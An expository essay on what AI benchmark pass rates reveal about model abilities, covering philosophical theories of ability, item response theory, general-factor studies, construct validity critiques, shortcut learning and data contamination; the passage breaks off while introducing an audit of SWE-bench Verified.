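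Jaster treats general and specific abilities both as proportions, taken over different sets of cases, so she doesn't have to decide which is more basic. Dispositionalists tend to treat general ability as more basic. John Maier took the opposite view in 2015, and in later work he explains a general ability as a pattern of options, meaning acts that are open to an agent at a time. He doesn't think facts about possible worlds can explain what an option is. Suppose a company permanently fits a model with a filter that blocks every mathematical answer. A dispositionalist can say that the model still has its general ability and that the filter masks it. On Maier's approach, solving a problem is never open to the model while the filter is on, so the model has the general ability only if the relevant circumstances include some without the filter. Jaster can give either answer, depending on whether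 we hold the filter fixed across cases.

### Frequent success without control

A high rate of success can still be a matter of luck. Kikkert points out that anyone rolling a fair die has a five in six chance of getting a number lower than six, but nobody who rolls a three has exercised an ability to roll low numbers. She concludes that an ability can be robust in two ways. An agent has local control over an act if she would still succeed in all the very nearest cases, where things are only slightly different. An act is globally available to her if she has the option of doing it in many kinds of circumstances. In the table, ◇ means that the agent has an option, R that success is robust in the very nearest cases, and Gen that something holds generally. The last example is an addition to Kikkert's.

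| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ◇A | S has the option of doing A | Rolling a six with a fair die |
| ◇RA | S has the option of doing A with local control | A learner driver parking well on one occasion |
| Gen ◇A | S generally has the option of doing A | Rolling a number lower than six |
| Gen ◇RA | S generally has the option of doing A with local control | An experienced driver parking |

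Kikkert requires success in *all* of the very nearest cases because a high chance of success at each step can still leave a low chance of success over a long series of steps. If a translator exercises her ability to translate each sentence of a text, she should thereby exercise her ability to translate the text. Suppose a 99% chance of success were enough for each sentence. If the text has a hundred sentences and her errors are independent, she has only about a 37% chance of getting them all right. A correct translation of the whole text would then be largely luck, even though she exercised an ability on every sentence.

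One objection is that able people sometimes fail. Kikkert replies that the claims without R allow for failure, and that even R concerns only the nearest cases. She counts a case as among the nearest if it is at least as normal for the task as the actual one. When Artemis hits the one archery target that her brother Apollo has not bewitched, she exercises her ability to hit targets, since she would also hit other ordinary targets, but not an ability to hit targets in bewitched surroundings, where she could easily have missed.

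Kikkert doesn't discuss language models, but if another run of the same prompt counts as a very near case, even a model that solves a problem on eight runs out of ten lacks local control over solving it. By that standard, five successes in five runs on the invented algebra problem are some evidence of local control, and two in five on the geometry problem are evidence against it, while the 60% pass rate alone isn't evidence either way.

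### From four problems to all the relevant cases

The researcher could treat that 60% as an estimate of Jaster's proportion for "this model can do competition mathematics", since both are successes divided by cases. But the pass rate covers only the twenty runs that took place. Jaster distinguishes the modal success rate from an agent's *track record*, the share of successes among her actual attempts. The track record is evidence, but ability depends on the modal rate. A pass rate is a track record of attempts arranged by someone other than the agent.

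The quality of the evidence depends on how the attempts were selected. If the researcher had drawn problems at random from all the relevant ones, they could estimate how far the 60% might be from the model's rate on the rest. But benchmark makers also choose problems for other reasons, such as ease of grading. The four problems all have whole-number answers, which are easy to grade. This requirement excludes problems that ask for a proof, although someone who says a student can do competition mathematics may well have proofs in mind.

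Jaster's denominator is also limited to cases in which the agent intends to perform the action, whereas a benchmark's usually includes every run. It is an open question whether a language model intends anything. But Jaster extends her view to smelling and digesting, which don't begin with an intention, so one could instead count the cases in which the model receives a problem. The denominator would then include every run, as it does in the benchmark.

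Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, thinks that leaving those cases out is a mistake for people. He imagines Emma, who always succeeds in taking a candy if she tries, but whose mind occasionally slips before she tries. Jaster's proportion for her is 100%, because it counts only cases in which she intends to take the candy, and the slips happen before she forms that intention. Yet Emma might not take the candy through no choice of her own, so her ability is slightly fallible.

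Storrs-Fox starts from a successful performance and asks how easily it could have failed. The fragility of the performance is the share of close situations in which the agent doesn't do the thing, after excluding those in which she intentionally doesn't do it. If she deliberately holds back in 10 of 100 close situations and unintentionally fails in 30 of the other 90, the fragility is 30/90, or one third. The ability is as fallible as the least fragile performance the agent could realistically give. On this account, a run in which a model loses track of the problem and returns nothing would count against its ability, but a deliberate refusal, if models are capable of one, would not. A benchmark that scores both as failures is therefore close to Storrs-Fox's account in how it treats lapses, but not in how it treats refusals.

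### Which cases count, and for how much

Jaster's definition depends on which cases count as relevant. Greco and Sosa appeal to normal conditions, but Kittle doubts that every task has a single set of them. Official memory competitions usually take place in near silence, so that is probably the best candidate for normal conditions for memorising a pack of cards. But Kittle's four memorisers all need music, so none of them has the ability if judged in silence.

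Kittle instead lets any set of circumstances define an ability. One objection is that a mediocre tennis player could then claim the ability to beat a grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts that this is a real ability, which someone who has never held a racquet lacks, but having it doesn't mean that the player can beat a champion. The same reply applies to a benchmark full of easy items. A model that passes it can solve problems like those, but it is a mistake to report the result as an ability to solve problems in general.

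Even when people agree on which cases are relevant, they can disagree about how much each kind should count. The pass rate gives the four branches of mathematics a quarter each. Suppose, generously, that the model's result on each problem is typical of its branch. For a tutoring service whose questions are 40% algebra, 30% number theory, 20% geometry and 10% combinatorics, the expected success rate is

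0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.78

The figure is 0.32 for a coach whose problems are 10% algebra, 10% number theory, 30% geometry and 50% combinatorics. Both figures come from the same twenty runs.

Counting more problems wouldn't remove the need for such choices. Algebra and combinatorics each have infinitely many possible problems, so counting them doesn't determine each branch's share. Jaster and Storrs-Fox both think that proportions among infinitely many cases make sense, though Storrs-Fox admits that explaining them is difficult.

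The weights in Jaster's full account do a different job. They reflect how well the agent performs, because playing a piece flawlessly counts for more than stumbling through it. Each performance gets a value from 0 to 1, and in her toy model the overall success rate is

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

R is the proportion of successes, and A is the average quality over all the relevant cases, counting each failure as zero. The multipliers m and n reflect how much reliability and quality matter in the context. Suppose one model writes acceptable but clumsy proofs for eight problems in ten, each worth 0.5, and another writes perfect proofs for five in ten. The first has R = 0.8 and A = 0.4, and the second has 0.5 for both. The second model scores higher only if quality counts more than three times as much as reliability. The formula counts failures twice, since each one lowers both R and A, but Jaster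 offers it only as an illustration and is open to others changing the details.

The average isn't always the right measure of quality either. Jaster thinks that we sometimes judge pianists by their best performance and might judge an emergency doctor by her worst. Counting a benchmark item as solved if any of five runs succeeds means judging the model by its best run. A hospital choosing a model to check prescriptions would have reason to judge it by its worst.

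### Where "enough" lies

Jaster doesn't specify what share of cases is large enough. She thinks that context sets the threshold, and that it should vary because people demand different degrees of ability on different occasions. Bolt counts as able to run his record time even if his success rate is very low. A model that solves a problem once in ten runs might count as able to solve it when people are asking whether any machine can, but not when a student wants help tonight.

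Storrs-Fox agrees that the threshold depends on context and adds that it is vague. He also sees a conflict with the possibility account, the standard theory in linguistics, which requires only one relevant case of success. If he has a tiny chance of hitting a distant pigeon with a shot, there is a relevant case in which he hits it, but it would usually be false to say that he can. His solution still requires only one case, but doesn't count a hit that could too easily have been a miss.

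So context settles which cases are relevant, how much they weigh and how many successes are enough. In discussing the possibility account, the Stanford Encyclopedia raises a worry about leaving so much to context. What people *mean* by "can" may plausibly change with their interests, but it is much less plausible that what someone is able to do depends on who is talking about her. Kittle's view suggests the reply that each set of circumstances defines a different ability, and the speakers' interests only determine which one they are talking about. The tutoring service and the coach are asking about different abilities of the same model, and its success rates on their problems would be the same if neither had asked.

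## The view that pass rates reveal a broad underlying capability

The tutoring service and the coach calculated expected success rates of 78% and 32% from the same twenty runs of the same model. Many researchers take differences like this to show that a pass rate can't be the model's capability. A student who scores 90% on an easy mathematics exam in the morning and 50% on a hard one in the afternoon hasn't become worse at mathematics, because each score reflects both her ability and the exam. Likewise, on this view, a benchmark score is evidence of something in the model that also affects its results on problems it hasn't been tested on.

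The view explains why a model that leads on one benchmark usually does well on others. If it is correct, a company choosing a model could also use pass rates to predict how well the model will do the company's own tasks, which is what the company most wants to know. The view fits the philosophical position that general abilities are more basic than specific ones. But its defenders need a method for inferring the underlying capability from scores, and a reason to think the capability is broad. Psychologists who test people have worked on both problems for more than a century.

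### From true scores to abilities

Their oldest method is classical test theory, which underlies the plain average. Its "true score" is the average that someone would get over many equivalent versions of the same test, not an underlying ability. If the researcher replaced the combinatorics problem with a second algebra problem that the model always solves, the model's true score would rise from about 60% to about 85%. The researcher can use classical test theory to estimate how much a score would vary if they repeated the test, and the theory predicts that scores on a longer test would vary less. But they can't use it to infer what the score implies about a test with different problems unless they also assume that both sets of problems are fair samples from the same larger collection.

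Item response theory separates the test-taker from the test. In the version that Jo and Wilson describe, simplified to a single ability, the chance that a model solves item i is

P(success on i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aᵢθ − bᵢ))

Here θ is the model's ability, bᵢ reflects the difficulty of the item, and aᵢ is its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The chance is 50% when aᵢθ equals bᵢ. Suppose one item is sharp, with a = 2 and b = 2, and another is blunt, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. A model of ability 1 has an even chance on both, but other models don't:

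| Ability θ | Chance on the sharp item | Chance on the blunt item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

A problem with an ambiguous question might be blunt, because strong models misread it almost as often as weak ones.

The curve never reaches 0% or 100%, so even a very able model can fail an easy item, and a single failure only lowers the estimate of its ability. Evaluators usually collect the results of many models on many items and look for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together make those results most probable. They also assume that among models of equal ability, those that solve one item are no more likely than the rest to solve another. This is a strong assumption, because it means that θ accounts for all the correlation between results on different items. An evaluator who doubts it can replace θ with several abilities, and the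 formula works in much the same way.

Two models with the same pass rate can come out with different abilities. Suppose both attempt two sharp items and two blunt ones, with the values above. The first model solves only the sharp items, and the second solves only the blunt ones, so both have a pass rate of 50%. The best estimate of ability is the θ at which

Σ aᵢφᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ)

where φᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and Pᵢ(θ) is the chance of success on item i. In other words, each success counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, and the estimate is the ability that would be expected to produce that weighted total. The first model's total is 4 out of a possible 5, which gives an ability of about 1.86. The second model's total is 1, which gives about 0.14.

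This can be unfair to the second model. An item may discriminate poorly because it is badly worded, but also because it requires an ability that the other items don't. If a test contains nine algebra problems and one geometry problem, success on the geometry problem may have little to do with success on the rest. A single-ability analysis would then assign the geometry problem a low discrimination and give it little weight, although it may be the only item that shows whether a model can do geometry.

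When two models attempt the same items, the formula gives extra credit for solving more discriminating items, but not for solving harder ones. Difficulty does matter when comparing results on different items. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models and found that one had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but a higher estimated ability on the word-category task, which had harder questions. The models ranked in mostly the same order under average accuracy and item response theory.

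### Skills, slips and guesses

Educational researchers also use skill-mastery models, formally called cognitive diagnostic models, which replace the scale with a list of skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. The evaluator decides in advance which skills each item needs. In Jo and Wilson's example, 3 + 4 − 1 needs addition and subtraction. The chance of success on an item is then

- 1 − s, if the test-taker has the skills the item needs
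- g, if not

The slip probability s is the chance that someone who has the skills fails an item, as when Austin's golfer misses a putt he could have holed. The guess probability g is the chance that someone who lacks them succeeds, as when Kenny spells "seize" correctly. In the DINA version, solving an item takes all of the listed skills. In the DINO version, any one of them is enough, which suits a problem that can be solved with either algebra or geometry.

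Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the skills for a problem, and sets s, the chance of failing despite having the skills, at 0.1 and g, the chance of succeeding without them, at 0.05. After one success, the probability that the model has the skills is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. If the problem were multiple choice with four options, g would be about 0.25, and one success would raise the probability to only about 78%.

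With the first pair of values, the model that solved its contest problem once in ten runs almost certainly lacks the skills. A model with the skills would fail only one run in ten on average, so nine failures would be very unlikely, whereas a model without them would quite often guess right once in ten runs. This conclusion depends on s, though. Someone who thinks that an able model can slip nine times in ten will interpret the same runs differently, so choosing s means answering the old question of how often an able agent may fail. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, which they are not if the model makes the same mistake every time.

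Estimates of a model's skills also depend on which skills the analysis includes. Jo and Wilson analysed the same AI models' answers with a simple skill-mastery model and again with a Bayesian network, in which some skills depend on others. Several of the AI models did badly at recommending films. In the simple model, only low social reasoning could explain this. The network also included world knowledge, which could explain part of the poor performance, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

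### Good at one benchmark, good at most

These methods estimate a capability of a kind the evaluator has already chosen. Separate evidence is needed to show that a single broad capability exists, and it usually comes from correlations between scores on different tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single general factor, g, influenced performance in all of them. Later researchers have found the same pattern in many human populations. The average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, and a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

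In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for the same pattern in AI. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository. Many of the models were near-copies, so they removed those with similar results, or with similar names and the same size, which left 591. Scores on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge were all positively correlated across these models. The average correlation was 0.73, well above the human figure.

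They had expected a general factor above four narrower ones, but that model gave impossible results, including negative variances. A simpler model fitted acceptably. It had a general factor for all twelve tests, one extra factor for reading and knowledge, and allowances for three pairs of very similar tests. A test's loading on the general factor is its correlation with that factor. The average of the squared loadings is the share of variation that the general factor accounts for, here 7.87 / 12, or 65.6%.

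The tests were less varied than that figure suggests. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with one another, so they were nearly one test counted three times, and none of the twelve involved spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated the factor, but point out that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. They also dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their own test. This is common in test design, but it removes some of the evidence against a common factor.

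Their sample may be a bigger problem. The models ranged from about 100 million parameters (a neural network's adjustable numbers) to more than 80 billion, and size correlated with the general factor at 0.54. If psychologists tested a group ranging from toddlers to adults, nearly every score would rise with age, producing a very strong general factor. Some of what Ilić and Gignac found could similarly reflect the difference between small and large models. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence, meaning how well a model can deal with something new, or achievement, meaning how much it has learned.

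Greg Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, provides more recent evidence. Burnham applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variation as possible, to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores each. The first component, which he calls general capability, captured about half the variation. All the weights he lists for it are positive and of similar size, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so he filled the gaps with estimates from the models with the most similar scores. This may make the data look a little more orderly than they are.

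The second component was much smaller, and only borderline when compared with components from random data. It had high positive weights for tasks such as operating a computer, and negative weights for visual tasks and difficult mathematics. Burnham couldn't see what these had in common until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all made by OpenAI.

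Epoch AI also publishes a single capability score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which at the time of Burnham's analysis combined 39 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It resembles item response theory, but each "item" is a whole benchmark. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, the expected score is

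1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the method estimates all these values together, it can compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link their benchmarks. Epoch AI's plain-language account, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describes the method as similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

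According to Burnham, the index's predicted scores match the models' actual scores very well. A good fit shows that one number summarises the data efficiently, but not that the number has any meaning beyond those data. *BRIDGE* (2026) offers some evidence that it might. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from models' results alone, again with item response theory, and then compares the estimates with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time by about the same factor. The estimates did not use human times, so the difficulty scale seems to reflect something about the tasks as well as the behaviour of the models that attempted them.

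### Rating the tasks first

All of these estimates depend on which models and benchmarks go into the analysis. If every model in a sample can write grammatical English, factor analysis won't find that ability, because a factor describes how models in a group differ rather than what any one of them can do. In a 2026 article, the ADeLe Team points out that studies of language models have found one, two or three factors depending on the models and tests, and that the Epoch index has the same weakness because its scale can shift as new models and benchmarks are added.

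Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues published the team's alternative, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, in *Nature* in April 2026. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), is to rate what each task demands on 18 scales before looking at how any model performs on it. Eleven scales are for capabilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the task is, since a model may have memorised a familiar one, and how much work it involves. Ten simple additions, for example, are harder to get entirely right than one, but take no more mathematical ability.

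Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above". As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can do a task at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4, though the researchers haven't yet calibrated the levels on real people. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks on the scales. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of the items and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. Agreement between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

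They then ran 15 language models on the items. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they took the items at each level of that scale, leaving out any that made a higher demand on another scale. They plotted the model's success rate at each level, fitted a falling S-shaped curve, and read off the level at which success drops to 50%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, that level was 4.3. Its chances of success are better than even below that level and worse than even above it, so it may still fail some of the easier items. The model got 62% of those items right. If the researchers filled the test with copies of the hardest items, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3.

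The scales can also explain results that look inconsistent. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models scored 90.5% on a benchmark of school mathematics and 13.3% on a set of very hard olympiad problems. Its estimated reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5, whereas the school problems typically demand 2 or less and the olympiad problems demand 4 or even 5. It also scored about 60% on both an easier olympiad set and a set of graduate-level science questions, but for different reasons. The science questions required less reasoning and more scientific knowledge.

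The most important test of the view that scores reveal something broader is whether the method can predict results on items outside the data used to build it. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor that used an item's demand ratings to estimate the probability that the model would solve it. They measured the predictor's performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen one the model failed. Random guessing scores 0.5, as does predicting the model's average pass rate for every item.

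| What the predictor had not seen | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The particular items | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did about as well as the demand-based predictor on new items from familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and lost more than the demand-based predictor on new benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to new material, though less so the further that material is from the original tests. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, gives a more impressive figure of about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. However, high accuracy is easy to reach when a model solves most of the items. OpenAI's o1 solved 84% of them, so always predicting success for it would be right 84% of the time.

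These results don't establish that a model has the particular abilities named on the scales. The predictor learned from the demand ratings and the model's record of successes and failures, not from the ability estimates. It also used the ratings for unusualness, amount of work and how easily someone could guess the answer, and the researchers say these three account for an important part of its success. The ability estimates for the strongest models are uncertain because the test contains few items at level 5. Some abilities are estimated above 5 only because the researchers extended the curve past the data, assuming that success falls to zero by level 20. The strongest of the 15 models date from around the end of 2024, so newer models would probably need harder items.

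### A common factor without a common ability

Most of this evidence shows that some models do better than others across many tasks. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in *A hierarchy without a general factor* (1916) that such a pattern doesn't imply a single underlying ability, though Spearman would have inferred one. Thomson used dice to make up scores on imaginary tests. Some tests shared some of their dice, but no factor was common to all the tests, and the scores still correlated in the pattern that Spearman had taken as proof of g.

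Thomson later developed the idea into a theory in which the mind contains a great many independent elements and each test draws on a different sample of them. Suppose a test-taker's score is the sum of the elements that the test draws on, and that the elements all vary equally from one test-taker to another. If test 1 draws on a randomly chosen share p₁ of the elements, and test 2 on a share p₂, the correlation between them will be about

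r = √(p₁p₂)

A single general factor with loadings of √p₁ and √p₂ would produce the same correlation. If every test drew on a random 73% of the elements, the average correlation would be 0.73, the figure Ilić and Gignac found, even though no single ability was common to all the tests. Their tests would only need to overlap a good deal, and tests made of English text plausibly do, since nearly all of them require a model to follow a question, keep track of what it refers to and recall common facts.

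Benchmark scores can also correlate when the tests have nothing in common. Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the rest. But customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of these abilities, and each new model is better than the last at all of them. The scores would then rise together because the same companies fund all the improvements, even though the abilities are not linked within the models.

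In the deep world, a high pass rate on competition mathematics is good evidence about almost any other intellectual task, while in the contingent world it is evidence only about tasks that developers also worked on. A company that plans to sell tutoring in Brazil would then have to know whether anyone had worked on mathematics in Portuguese, which it couldn't learn from the pass rate.

Burnham thinks AI has resembled both worlds at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to predict text from the web, overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. He takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on writing software and long computer tasks, and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers'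 heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be strange if improving one ability improved them all. He adds that there might still be a lot of transfer between tasks despite this spending.

The results from ADeLe give evidence both for and against this view. Models trained to reason at length did better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at tasks that involve understanding other people's minds, which looks like transfer. But knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, so at least two things seem to vary separately. Zhou and colleagues also compared different families of models, not the same model before and after it learned to reason, so other differences in training could explain the social improvement. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, extends the index to four abilities. It gives another reason to doubt a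 single scale, which is that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no one order of difficulty fits both.

An experiment could separate the possibilities better than more correlations. Researchers could train several copies of one model, each on a single kind of task, such as geometry, translation or planning, and test every copy on all the kinds of task. Every copy should improve at most tasks if one ability lies behind the scores, but only at its own if the abilities are separate. On Thomson's account, the copy trained on geometry should improve most at the tasks that share the most elements with geometry, and not at all at tasks that share none. A weaker test, which needs no training, is to compare models of the same size built in the same year with similar budgets. If the correlations between benchmarks mostly disappeared among these models, size and spending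 would probably have been responsible for them.

Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that wasn't in their training data, and checking whether the results still follow the general capability component. If they did, developers' work on that task would be an unlikely explanation. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. He also suspects that new benchmarks get more attention when the leading models do badly on them. The well-known benchmarks available for such a test may therefore not be typical of the tasks that models have never seen.

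## The view that pass rates describe only the tested tasks

If outsiders can't tell which tasks are new to a model, one response is to claim much less. On this view, a pass rate records only how a model did on certain items under certain conditions, and gives no grounds for conclusions about other tasks. The researcher whose model succeeded in 12 of 20 runs at four contest problems may report that result, but not conclude from it that the model can do competition mathematics, or even that it would do about as well on four other problems.

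Few people hold the strict view that pass rates describe only the tested tasks. Most critics of benchmarks accept some inference to very similar tasks, and object mainly to describing scores as measures of "reasoning" or "language understanding". The strict view is still a useful starting point, because anyone who claims more has to justify the further inference.

### A thousand easy trials

Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, imagine an agent that has to find its way through an environment to a reward. It succeeds in 50 of 100 trials, a pass rate of 50%. The evaluators then add 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of the agent. If the agent succeeds in all of them, its pass rate becomes

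(50 + 1,000) / (100 + 1,000) = 1,050 / 1,100 ≈ 95%

The agent is no better at navigating than it was before. If the evaluators had instead added 1,000 trials that it always fails, the rate would have dropped to about 5%. They could have produced almost any pass rate by choosing which trials to include.

Someone who believes in an underlying capability can reply that this only shows that a plain average is a bad way to measure it. Under item response theory, the added trials would count as very easy, and the estimate of the agent's ability would hardly change. Burnell and colleagues themselves take this side, and propose sorting trials by the features that make them harder, such as the size of the reward and its distance, then averaging the agent's success rates over combinations of features instead of over trials. Suppose the original 100 trials fall equally into ten combinations, and the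 agent always succeeds in five and always fails in the other five. If the 1,000 easy trials form an eleventh combination, the average rises only from 50% to 55%.

This average still depends on which features the evaluators thought of. Burnell and colleagues tried their method on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics competition. They expected that whether a reward was on the agent's left or right would make no difference, and for the agents as a whole it made very little. But one agent, Sparklemotion, did fairly well when the reward was on its left and badly when it was on its right. An average over size and distance alone would have hidden this. The sceptic argues that the list of relevant features comes from the evaluators' theory of the task, and that the scores can't show that the list is complete.

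### One set of items, many descriptions

*On the Measure of a Model* states the gap between a score and a broader claim formally. Let f(t) be a model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1. A benchmark score summarises performance on a fixed set of tasks S, for instance by averaging:

score = average of f(t) over the tasks in S

The model's generality is its expected performance over a whole environment of tasks, where Q gives the probability of meeting each one:

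generality = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

Unless S is a random sample from Q, the score gives no indication of how far apart the two numbers are.

Usually nobody has specified Q, so the question is whether the benchmark measures what its name suggests, which psychologists call construct validity. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, made an early and influential case that well-known benchmarks lack it. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything. It has a Tall Hall, a Carrot Room, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think benchmarks for "general" vision or language resemble this museum, because each is a finite collection with rather arbitrary categories, and adding more categories wouldn't fix that.

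One example Raji and colleagues give is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received about 30, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve. Raji and colleagues accept that a good score shows that a model's performance generalises across GLUE's tasks, but they deny that this amounts to understanding language, partly because the tasks don't systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, such as handling negation. Another example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs for testing object recognition. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. If its makers had searched the web in Hindi, they would have collected very different pictures of weddings, and even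 of spices.

Raji and colleagues also distinguish between defining a task by a description, such as "solve competition mathematics problems", and defining it by a set of examples. This makes the strict view harder to dismiss, because many descriptions fit the same examples. The researcher's four contest problems are also four problems with whole-number answers, four problems in English, and four problems that a person can solve without a calculator. The pass rate is 60% under each description, so it gives no reason to prefer one. The choice can matter in practice. The AIME, an American mathematics contest that many AI developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that a model's AIME score wouldn't predict how the model does with larger numbers.

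Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, add that there can be more than one way to pass. A scholar and a printed answer key can both get 100% on an exam. Knowing the subject is enough to get that score but isn't required, so the score alone doesn't show knowledge. Saxon and colleagues doubt that combining many benchmarks solves the problem, and would prefer tests built for particular jobs. Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a traveller a bereavement discount that didn't exist, and a Canadian court held the airline liable. They think that general benchmarks could hardly have predicted this mistake, but that Air Canada could have tested the chatbot on the airline's policies.

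### How benchmark makers choose and check their items

These criticisms concern particular benchmarks, and others might be better. Bean and colleagues studied how common the problems are. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

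| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) covered concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways or can't define clearly, such as harmlessness. For the strict view, though, the most important finding is that more than four in five benchmarks didn't use random selection.

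The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review shows that benchmark makers seldom did the work that would justify a broader claim, but not that their scores fail to generalise, since a haphazard set of items can still predict performance on other tasks well.

### Right answers without the ability

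More direct evidence that a high score can mislead comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system decides whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems trained on MNLI, a popular collection of sentence pairs, had learned the shortcut of answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut correctly finds that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly answers yes when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge".

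The collection's training set had 2,158 pairs that supported the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, so a system that followed it would be right on about 89% of these pairs. McCoy and colleagues wrote a new test that included many pairs on which the shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the wrong answer. They tested four systems with high MNLI scores, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. The systems were almost always right when the shortcut was right, but when it was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

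These systems are far weaker than today's, and they improved when McCoy and colleagues added examples like the new ones to their training, so the experiment is no evidence that current models use the same shortcuts. It does show that the MNLI score could not distinguish a system that understood the sentences from one that matched words. The systems could reliably label the kind of pair that MNLI mostly contained, but that ability is much narrower than "natural language inference" suggests.

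Shortcuts can be hard to foresee. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, describes a system that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs but relied partly on whether the picture included a ruler. Rulers were more common in doctors' photographs of malignant tumours.

Memorisation is a simpler way to get the same result. The text that a model learns from may contain a benchmark's questions and answers, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the items and always gets those right, and that it solves a share p of the others. Its pass rate is

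m + (1 − m)p

A model that has memorised a quarter of a benchmark's items and solves 60% of the rest scores 70%, the same as a model that has memorised none and solves 70%. Predicting how each would do on new items requires knowing what share of the benchmark it had memorised, which can't be worked out from the pass rate.

### An audit of a programming benchmark

In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presented a benchmark of 500 programming problems, all checked by experienced engineers, as a more reliable test of models' ability to solve real-world software issues. The problems come from bug reports and feature requests in public Python projects. A model reads the report or request and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. AI developers soon began reporting their benchmark scores with nearly every major release.

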